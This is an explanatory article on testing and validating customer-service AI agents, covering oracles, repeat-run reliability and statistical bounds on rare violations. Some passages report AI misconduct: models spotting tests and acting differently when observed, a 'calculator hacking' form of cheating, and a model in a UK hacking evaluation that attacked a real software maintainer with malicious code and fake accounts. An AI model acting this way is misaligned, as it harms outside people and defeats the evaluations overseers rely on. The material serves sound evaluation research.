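# Validating AI agents whose possible outputs are too many to list

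## What validating an AI agent involves, and why its outputs cannot be listed

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is any program the model can start, such as a database search, a payment system or an email sender. Validating an agent means gathering evidence that it behaves as it should in the job its owner gives it. An engineer can sometimes validate a very small program by listing every possible output and checking each one. Nobody can do this for an agent, because it writes free text and chooses the order of its steps, so even a single task has too many possible outputs to list. People who deploy agents rely on partial evidence instead. They test selected cases, write down rules, check individual actions, monitor the agent in use and review samples of its work afterwards.

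### An agent in a shop

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service agent with 12 tools, including ones to look up orders, verify a customer's identity and issue refunds. The agent handles 100,000 runs a month. Each run is one customer's case from first message to last and may take up to 30 steps.

At each step the model receives a text containing the shop's instructions, a description of every tool, and whatever has happened so far in the run. It then produces one action, either a message to the customer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments (for a refund, an order number and an amount). A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model produces its next action. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the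 harness and the model together. A shop that rewrites its tool descriptions should therefore expect to test again, even if the model is the same.

A trace is the full record of one run, with its inputs, actions and tool results in order. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The agent asks for her email address and postcode, calls the identity tool with them and gets back a match. It looks up the order, finds that she paid $60 and offers to refund that amount to her card. Once she agrees, it calls the refund tool and tells her the money is on its way. The agent has taken six actions, of which three are messages and three are tool calls.

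These figures are plausible. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a retail service desk for testing agents, with 15 tools and a limit of 30 actions per task. Its written policy requires the agent to authenticate every customer at the start, even one who volunteers a user ID.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and each can go wrong differently. Looking up an order can expose one customer's data to another. A mistaken refund changes the shop's records and moves money. A message can be false even though it changes nothing in the database. For example, the agent might promise the money by tomorrow when the bank takes a week, or report a refund that it never issued. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to compare what the agent told the customer with what the tools returned and with the shop's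 policy. A trace therefore has to include the messages and tool results, not just the tool names and arguments.

### How many runs are possible

The set of all traces that an agent could produce is its output space. A rough count of it can start with tool names alone. If the shop's agent calls one of its 12 tools at every step, there are 12 possibilities for the first step, 12 × 12 for the first two, and for a run of 30 steps

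12³⁰ ≈ 2 × 10³²

sequences. At 100,000 runs a month, and with no sequence ever coming up twice, the shop would need about 2 × 10²⁶ years to see them all. This count ignores messages. With "write to the customer" as a thirteenth option, it rises to about 2.6 × 10³³.

It also leaves out the details of each action. A refund on a $60 order can take any of 6,000 values in whole cents. A reply with just 20 places where either of two words would do has 2²⁰ versions, or about a million. The results that tools return also vary, and they affect whether an action is right. The same refund call is right if the lookup showed a broken kettle and no earlier refund, but wrong if it showed that the shop paid the money back last week.

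Most of these sequences are absurd, such as thirty refunds in a row, but even the plausible ones are too many to check. With only two sensible choices at each step, there are 2³⁰ sequences, about a billion, and the shop would need almost 900 years to get through them. Leaving out the absurd ones is also risky, because the shop would want to know if its agent refunded the same order three times.

Other software can also have more possible inputs than anyone could test. A function that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, which is more than the agent's sequences of tool names. Programmers trust it without trying them all because the same short procedure handles every input and anyone can work out the right sum. Testers of larger programs group inputs that the program should treat alike into classes and try a few from each. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic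 AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that this works best when requirements are stable enough to define the classes. The paper attributes the difficulty with agents more to how weakly anyone can specify the right behaviour than to a larger input space.

A tester also cannot assume that an agent treats similar cases alike. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists harmless changes that a dependable agent should withstand, such as a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or a database returning its columns in a different order. The agent's behaviour can also vary between runs when nothing has changed. A passed test therefore gives direct evidence about one trace but only indirect evidence about similar traces.

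### Verification and validation

Engineers make two checks on whether a system behaves as it should. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, which is a written statement, in words or in logic, of what it may, must and must not do. Validation checks that the system's behaviour is right for its intended use. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats both questions.

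NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a standard on AI testing, takes its definitions from ISO 9000, the international standard on quality management. It adds that a tester can verify a system against its requirements without knowing much about who will use it, but to validate the system, the tester must know the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation that runs it.

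The terms "verification" and "validation" do not have settled meanings. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with binding checks, notes that writers on agents use "verification" for anything from a model's criticism of its own answer to formal proof. The draft of NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was open for comments on the definitions of both terms until October 2026.

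*VReAct* also distinguishes between checking whether a condition holds in one execution, which its checks do, and establishing that it holds in all of them. A reader of a trace can often tell whether that run met the specification, but reading more traces cannot fully establish that the agent meets it across all possible outputs. A mathematical proof could do so in principle, but NIST considers formal verification of large models generally out of reach.

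For the shop, behaviour is correct if it meets the specification, and appropriate if it suits the customer, the shop and the situation. The two usually coincide, but they can differ in cases that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. Suppose the specification requires the account holder to confirm his identity before any refund, and a widow writes to return a coat that her husband ordered the week before he died. An agent that keeps asking her to have him confirm his identity is behaving correctly but plainly failing at its job.

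An agent can also fail a test while producing a good result. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which failed the test as written but gave the customer a better solution. A real airline might have objected, so validating an agent requires first deciding whose needs count.

### The same refund by two routes

In a second run of the kettle example, the customer supplies only an order number. The agent looks up the order, issues the $60 refund and confirms it. The shop's database holds the same refund as after the first run, and the money happens to go to the right person. But a stranger who had read the order number off the parcel could have obtained the same refund, perhaps as a gift card. Because the agent skipped the identity check, the run breaks the specification even though it caused no harm. Cao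 and colleagues call such a case a corrupt success.

Anyone who checks only the end state will miss policy violations that leave it unchanged. Yao and colleagues score their tasks by comparing the final database with the expected one and checking the agent's replies for required facts. They acknowledge that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent might process a return without getting the explicit confirmation the policy requires.

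Two replies to a customer whose parcel is three days late can both be acceptable even if they share almost no wording. One might apologise at length, explain that snow has delayed the courier, and offer a choice between waiting and a refund. The other might give the new delivery date in a single line and mention that the customer can still cancel.

Some differences between traces matter a great deal, and others don't matter at all. Anthropic advises against grading agents on a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not anticipate. Yet its own example of a refund task requires a call to an identity tool, along with a refund of at most $100. The advice and the example are compatible if a test requires only the steps that the specification makes obligatory. The shop's agent must check identity before it issues the refund, but it can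 look up the order before or after the delivery record.

### Terms for judging a run

A test oracle is whatever decides if a test result is right. It can be an expected answer, a rule, a program, a person or a model. In the kettle example, an oracle that compares the refund in the database with the expected one passes both runs, but one that also searches the trace for a successful identity check before the refund fails the second run. An oracle that compares the agent's words with one stored reply would reject one of the two good answers about the late parcel. Oracles that judge open-ended behaviour well are hard to make.

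An oracle's rules often come from the specification. The shop's specification might state that the agent may refund an order up to the price paid, must verify identity first, and must not refund the same item twice. Most specifications are in ordinary language, though engineers can put some rules into a formal logic that a program can check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that authentication must come before access to data.

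A violation is a run in which the agent breaks the specification or otherwise acts inappropriately, so the refund without an identity check and the reply to the widow both count. The violation rate is the share of runs in use that are violations. Rabanser and colleagues use a related measure, compliance, which is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a fixed list of constraints. Compliance is narrower because conduct that no constraint covers cannot lower it.

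A monitor is a program, model or person that reads traces during or after a run and flags suspect ones. Its miss rate is the share of violations that it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs that it flags. Say that 100 of the shop's 100,000 runs in a month are violations, and that a monitor flags 80 of them along with 999 of the other 99,900. Its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 1%. The second figure looks much the better, but it applies to a far larger number of runs, and here it yields about twelve false alarms for every violation found. (A real shop would not know the figure of 100. It would have to estimate it.)

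### Before, during and after a run

Before use, the shop runs its agent on chosen cases in a copy of its systems, where a wrong refund costs nothing. Such a test suite has low coverage, meaning that it includes only a small share of the agent's activity. During a run, a runtime check examines a proposed action before it takes effect, and can let it pass, block it or send it to a person. This check could have stopped the second kettle refund, whereas a monitor reading the trace an hour later could only have reported it. Afterwards, people audit selected traces to find violations or estimate how common they are. Anthropic describes a similar division of work, with automated tests before launch and monitoring in production for unanticipated failures, and recommends turning the failures that users report into new test cases.

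## Why passing a set of tests is weak evidence about an agent

Suppose the shop writes 200 test cases and runs its agent once on each, in a copy of its systems. The agent passes them all, and the manager concludes that it will behave well with customers. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The cases cover the situations that matter.
2. Whoever or whatever grades the runs can tell a good one from a bad one.
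3. A repeat of the same case would give the same result.
4. The agent behaves in tests as it does in use.
5. The system that passed is the system that the shop deploys.

All five assumptions are so nearly true of a pocket calculator that nobody states them, but any of them can be false for an agent, and one false assumption is enough to invalidate the inference. Testers have a partial remedy for each assumption.

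### Do the cases cover what matters?

The shop can sort its customers' situations into classes, as testers of larger programs do. It might use what the customer wants (six kinds of request), the result of the identity check (match, mismatch or no answer) and the state of the order (five states, from "not yet sent" to "already refunded"). That makes 6 × 3 × 5 = 90 classes, so 200 tests allow about two per class. This grid is much better than 200 cases thought up without a system, because it includes combinations that people are unlikely to think of, such as a change of address on an order that the shop has already refunded.

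However, the grid only helps with the dimensions that the tester listed. Suppose the agent goes wrong when a customer has two orders for the same kettle. If the number of matching orders is not one of the dimensions, the shop can test every class and still miss the failure.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeAudit, a program that looks for gaps of this kind by listing patterns of tool calls. It prompts a language model to write out chains of calls that a real user might trigger with a given set of tools, and to work out how each chain could end badly. In the shop, the lookup might return two orders and the agent might pick one without asking. The agent might also issue a refund using an amount that has changed since it read the order, or never check that the refund went through. SafeAudit then turns each pattern into concrete cases with different users,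 including some who have told the agent not to ask follow-up questions. In the main experiment, it produced 25 patterns per environment and 20 cases per pattern, or 500 cases per environment.

New test cases are useful only if they differ from the old ones in a way that matters, and similarity of wording is a poor guide to that. Chen and colleagues therefore judge novelty by whether safety rules drawn from the old cases also prevent unsafe behaviour in the new ones. From each case in an existing safety benchmark, they extract a short rule that would have prevented the unsafe behaviour, then keep a small set of rules that together cover the whole benchmark. They add these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. A generated case counts as "uncovered" if the agent still acts unsafely with all the rules in place.

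Chen and colleagues report that more than 20% of unsafe patterns remain uncovered across three benchmarks. In their main experiment, the share of generated cases that were uncovered ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% over 36 combinations of environment and model. In an online-shopping environment, it was 58.2% when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and 24.6% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Among stronger models, it ranged across five environments from 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and from 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. None of these is still a leading model.

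These figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave, since SafeAudit designs its cases to provoke misbehaviour. They also don't cleanly measure gaps in the benchmarks, because an uncovered case may be one that the benchmark never tested for, or one where the agent had a suitable rule and ignored it. The second possibility is presumably part of why the figure falls so much with a better model. The model that labels runs as safe or unsafe is also only 91.5% accurate, so its error rate is higher than the lowest figures. The evidence that gaps exist is still convincing, because SafeAudit found more uncovered cases than direct prompting in every environment, and did so under a second judge too. For the shop, the method is a low-effort way to find missing tests, but it can't show that it has found them all. The uncovered share rose as SafeAudit generated more cases and then levelled off, but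 Chen and colleagues don't claim completeness because they regard the space of unsafe interactions as unbounded.

### Can anyone judge the results?

Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of knowing what result a test should produce. The problem is worst for messages because no single stored answer covers every good reply, as in the late parcel example.

Stored answers can also be wrong. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues cite an outside review that found errors in 24 of them, including wrong expected answers and ambiguous instructions. When they measured only the other 26, every agent's accuracy rose. The agents also appeared better at judging their own work, because the errors had made them seem overconfident on tasks they had solved.

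Property-based testing avoids the need for stored answers. The tester states something that must be true of every run, and a program generates many varied cases and checks that it holds in each. Two properties for the shop are that refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid, and that no refund comes before a successful identity check. The program could generate ten thousand orders with odd prices, partial returns and earlier refunds, and nobody would have to work out the correct refund for any of them. But properties like these rule out certain errors without determining what the agent should have done, so an agent that refuses every refund satisfies both.

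Metamorphic testing compares two runs. The tester changes a case in a way that should have a known effect on the result, and checks that it does. Let R(c) be the set of refunds that the agent issues in case c, each recorded as an order number, an amount and a method of payment. Take the kettle case as c, and make a second case c′ by rewording the customer's messages while leaving the order, her identity details and the database as they were. The relation is

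R(c′) = R(c).

In the first run, the customer writes "my kettle arrived broken" and gets $60 back on her card. In the second, she writes three rambling paragraphs that say the same thing and gets $45. The relation fails, so at least one run is wrong. The test does not show which, but a reviewer has only two traces to read. Other changes give other relations. If the price of the kettle doubles to $120, the refund should double. If the postcode no longer matches the account, R(c′) should be empty.

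A relation of this kind also holds when both runs are wrong in the same way, so an agent that skips the identity check every time passes the rewording test. An agent can also vary between identical runs, so one mismatch might be chance, and the tester has to repeat both cases and compare how often each result occurs.

The easiest oracle to build for an agent that changes records compares the final database with the expected one. This comparison can pass a run that broke the rules on the way, as happened with the kettle refund made without an identity check. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents act before they have grounds to. Each of their 656 cases lists the facts that the agent must establish before it takes an action with consequences, and a program records what the agent has read and where. If the task is to refund a duplicate charge,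 C2, reading an amount of $49.99 on charge C1 does not count as evidence about C2, even if the two amounts are the same.

The tests covered ten pairings of a model with a harness. On cases that called for a single action, between 37% and 67% of the agents' attempts to act came before the required evidence was complete. When agents waited for the evidence, they then acted correctly 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the pairings and 83% of the time in the other.

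The ledger's verdict is the same every time, and no model or person has to judge the run, but someone had to write down the required evidence for every case. The ledger also covers only what agents do with tools, so it would not catch a false promise to a customer. The shop would probably need several oracles: property checks on every trace, a database comparison for cases where only one end state is right, and a person or a model to read the messages.

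### Would the same case pass again?

The agent passed each of the 200 cases once. Language models normally choose each next word partly by chance, so a second attempt at the same case may produce a different result. Some models let developers turn this randomness off, but small numerical differences in how servers process requests can still change the output.

τ-bench made this variation part of the score. A second language model plays the customer and words its messages differently each time, so a repeat is a slightly different conversation about the same problem. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, then

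pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

An agent that scores 90% on single runs may have only a 43% chance of correctly handling all eight of eight customers with the same problem. An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here pass@8 would be almost exactly 100%. That measure suits a programmer who can generate eight drafts and keep the best, but it doesn't suit the shop, which can't choose among refunds after issuing them.

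The figure of 43% assumes that every task is equally hard. If the agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases, and running each task once does not show where. The difference matters to the shop because it can find a consistent failure once and then send all such cases to a person, whereas a random failure can affect any customer.

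The 2024 paper tested models that developers have since replaced. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. They ran each task five times and measured outcome consistency. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five.

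Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | How Rabanser and colleagues measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task, compared by outcome, actions and cost | Low outcome consistency in all models; similar actions on repeats, but in a varying order |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, tool failures with a probability of 20%, changed data formats | Most models coped well with failures and new formats; many still did worse after rewording |
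| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence after a task, compared with its result | Confidence now matches average success better; telling successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not clearly on GAIA |
| Safety | A model's reading of each trace for broken constraints and their severity | Fewer violations in newer models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind |

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task, and so vary more between runs.

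The overall score leaves out safety because an average can hide rare disasters. The separate safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, has some of the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a grave one (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. The shop would consider a leaked home address worse than a clumsily handled return, even if the two agents' scores were the same.

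Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for judging all agents, and the τ-bench results come from just 26 tasks. Whatever the exact scores, the shop should run each case several times, record the share of successes, and include reworded versions, since these still cause more trouble than broken tools do.

### Does the agent behave the same in a test?

A model that can tell a test from real work might behave differently in the two. It might recognize a test from the data, since test customers are often called Jane Doe and a test database may hold only forty orders, all at round prices.

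Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

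The models may partly be responding to style. All of them rated real transcripts as more genuine when a Claude model had produced them. Li and colleagues attribute about 11% of the variation in scores to which model wrote the transcript, and they partly correct for this. Because they asked the models directly, their results show that models can recognise a test, but not how often models consider the question unprompted or act on it.

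The evidence on whether an agent acts differently when it thinks it is being tested is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned being tested, and more when the experimenters removed such reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests when they thought they were being observed. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that what models say about being tested has little effect on what they do. The effect seems to depend on the model and the situation, so a tester cannot assume that it is absent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on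 a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test, as happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. The institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs it took actions that were outside the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts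 to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as a simulated character. The institute says that no real-world harm resulted.

In the institute's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before it submitted the code, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With all 16 statements added, it kept attacking in every sample they observed, although when they asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

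A tester therefore learns little about how an agent will act by asking it what it would do. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap in more ordinary work. One pairing built on GLM-5.2 judged 97.7% of proposed actions correctly when it only had to say whether to allow them, but completed between 12% and 34% of the cases when it had to gather the evidence and act.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a tempting out-of-scope target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did so.

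By these figures, Anthropic's later models behave far better than Mythos 5. But the later models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the later models may have been better at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better in a setting it believed was real, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

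The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said that nothing in the test was real. That seems right, given that Mythos 5 reasoned the same way about an actual person. It is less clear how far the results apply to a shop, because all the exercises were hard hacking problems with the safeguards off.

The best available fix is to build tests from real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as models do in real use, and far less often than in OpenAI's traditional tests. The shop could build tests the same way from its own past conversations.

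A developer could also check how realistic its tests are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how often the model mentioned being tested in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests where users tried to trick the model into breaking its rules, where some suspicion may be useful. This check only catches suspicions that a model puts into words. Li and colleagues cite evidence that models that don't reason at length before answering mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of it.

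### Is it still the same system?

In the month after the tests, the model's supplier releases a new version, the shop adds a tool for issuing vouchers, and someone edits the instructions to make the agent sound warmer. The 200 passes are now results for an earlier version of the agent. The new tool can affect even cases that don't involve vouchers. For example, a customer owed a $60 refund to her card may now be offered store credit.

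Lin and colleagues tested how much the harness, the software around a model, affects results by running five models in two harnesses each on the same 570 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 4.4 percentage points more often in its own company's harness than in a shared one, and GLM-5.2 succeeded 6.8 points less often. For the other three models, the average differences were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. Qwen3.8-Flash had nearly the same success rate in both harnesses, but its results differed on 134 cases: 75 succeeded only in one harness and 59 only in the other. Some of that is run-to-run variation, since Lin and colleagues counted a case as a success if two of its three runs succeeded. Still, a team that tracks only the overall pass rate could replace one set of failures with another without noticing.

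The obvious remedy is to record the model version, instructions and tool descriptions the agent used when it passed the tests, and to rerun the tests when any of them changes. Rabanser and colleagues advise repeating the tests over time even when the agent stays the same, because the databases and data formats around it change.

Replaying old conversations with a new model also helps, since it can show before release how the model would handle last month's customers. Williams and colleagues tested such forecasts on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. In the 13 cases where they could compare replay with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

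Replay's estimates of the actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, though it did better on most of the rates that changed a lot. Its worst estimate was for a form of cheating the researchers call "calculator hacking", which it predicted would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 turns. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

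Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and real environments, such as tools whose results depend on outside records, rather than from changes in what users asked. This matters more for the shop than for a chatbot. If the shop replays the kettle conversation against today's database, the lookup will show that the customer has already received her $60, and a good agent will refuse to pay her again. To replay the case fairly, the shop has to save a copy of the relevant records with the conversation.

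## What a finite number of tests can show about rare failures

Suppose the shop has dealt with all five assumptions. It draws its test cases at random from the problems customers bring, judges every run without error, and tests exactly the system that it will deploy. The agent passes all 200 tests. The shop can then work out how high the violation rate might still be, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero, because an agent that goes wrong on average once in 500 runs has a 67% chance of passing 200 tests.

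### The rule of three

Let p be the violation rate, and assume that the runs are independent, so that a violation in one run doesn't change the chance of a violation in another. Each run passes with probability 1 − p, so n runs all pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent with a violation rate of 1% passes 200 tests with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, which is too high to rule that rate out. At a rate of 2%, the probability is only 1.8%. By convention, testers usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

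p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 200 tests, the bound is 1.49%. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a month at that rate, in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.49% | 1,490 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 570 |
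| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, might still comply with one such request in 174.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before the tests. Nor is the bound an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero.

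Some evaluators already plan their tests this way. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses the rule of three to conclude that it needs a few hundred runs per condition to show that an agent does damage less than 1% of the time.

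Higher confidence requires more tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that engineers ran the larger number of tests on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

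If the agent fails a test, the shop can still calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the shop would need about 4,700 tests with one failure, or 6,300 with two. This only works if the shop doesn't change the agent. If the agent commits a violation in run 2,500 and the shop rewrites its instructions, the change might introduce a new fault. Littlewood's conservative advice is therefore to treat the repaired program as a new one and restart the count.

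Even starting again can mislead if the shop does it often. Suppose the true rate is exactly at the bound and none of the edits changes it. Each round of testing has a 5% chance of a clean result, so after ten rounds there is a 40% chance that at least one was clean. The shop should therefore report how many rounds it took.

Littlewood also shows that after a system has run for some time without failing, one can claim only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. If the shop's agent passes 3,000 tests, the shop can claim only roughly even odds that the next 3,000 runs will be free of violations, and the shop handles more runs than that in a day.

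### What counts as one test

The n in these formulas is the number of independent tests. If the shop runs each of its 200 cases 15 times to see how much the agent varies, it has 3,000 runs but much less information than 3,000 separate cases would give. Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per case and ρ measures how similar the results within a case are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 2.4, so the 3,000 runs are worth about 1,250 independent ones. With ρ = 1 they are worth only 200. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly when calculating a formal bound.

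Developers don't always say what they counted in their published results. As Kaur describes, Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts had led its model Claude 2 to produce a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful responses, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what matters to users.

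Counting steps as tests would be a bigger mistake, because later steps depend on earlier ones. A hundred clean runs of 30 steps contain 3,000 clean actions, but they are only 100 tests, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% of runs. The model's input at step 20 includes everything that happened in the first 19 steps. If the agent matched the customer to the wrong account at step 2, the order lookup, the refund and the confirmation may all be wrong. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, similarly treat everything an operating system does from start-up to shut-down as a single trial, however many inputs it handles in between.

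The dependence between steps also makes it hard to convert a violation rate per step into a rate per run. If every step had a 0.1% chance of a violation regardless of earlier steps, a 30-step run would have a probability of 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%, of containing at least one. If each affected run instead contained ten violations, the same rate per step would mean that only 0.3% of runs were affected.

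One of Ladkin and Littlewood's two further conditions is that the tester must detect every failure. If the shop's oracle misses 20% of violations, 3,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of violations it can detect, and therefore 0.125% on the rate of all violations.

The other condition is that the inputs in later use must have the same distribution as those in the tests. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not enough. Their example is a program with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The program has years of faultless operation on record because ordinary users never entered that combination. A new user whose work happens to include it will see the program fail repeatedly. Kaur makes the general point that, without some assumption connecting the test cases to real use, a test run with no failures places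 no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

### Tasks with several stages

A tester can sometimes learn more from a few tests by dividing a task into stages. Suppose a fraudster who wants the refund for someone else's order has to get through four stages with the shop's agent: learning the order's details, passing the identity check, getting a false story about damage accepted, and having the money paid as a gift card. The shop tests each stage separately by having a simulated fraudster start there ten times, and all 40 attempts fail.

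In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a record shows about agents that might complete a dangerous task in stages, such as acquiring resources for themselves. The same arithmetic applies to the fraudster. If each stage has the same chance p of success, all 40 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 0.025, for the 97.5% confidence they use, gives an upper bound on p of about 8.8%. That bound is weak for any single stage, but the fraud needs all four stages to succeed, and p⁴ is only about 0.00006.

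The chance that the fraudster eventually succeeds then depends on what he loses when an attempt fails. Let B be the number of attempts he makes, counting each try at a stage as one.

If every failure sends him back to the beginning, he needs four successes in a row. Such a streak can start at B − 3 places, so his chance is at most

(B − 3)p⁴,

which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185. If he instead keeps the progress he has made, he needs any four successes among his B attempts, and his chance could exceed 1% at the eleventh attempt. The same 40 tests therefore cover either 169 attempts or 10.

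The gap widens with scale. To show that the risk of completing four stages is at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, a tester needs about 1,200 clean tests if failure erases all progress and about 16 million if it erases none. If the shop makes a failed identity check end the conversation and cancel whatever the customer had established, fraud becomes harder and the shop needs fewer tests to show that the risk is low.

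These calculations assume that, at every stage and whatever happened earlier, a fraudster's real chance of success is no higher than in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and their tests don't check it. A skilled fraudster might do better than the simulated one, or find a route that skips a stage.

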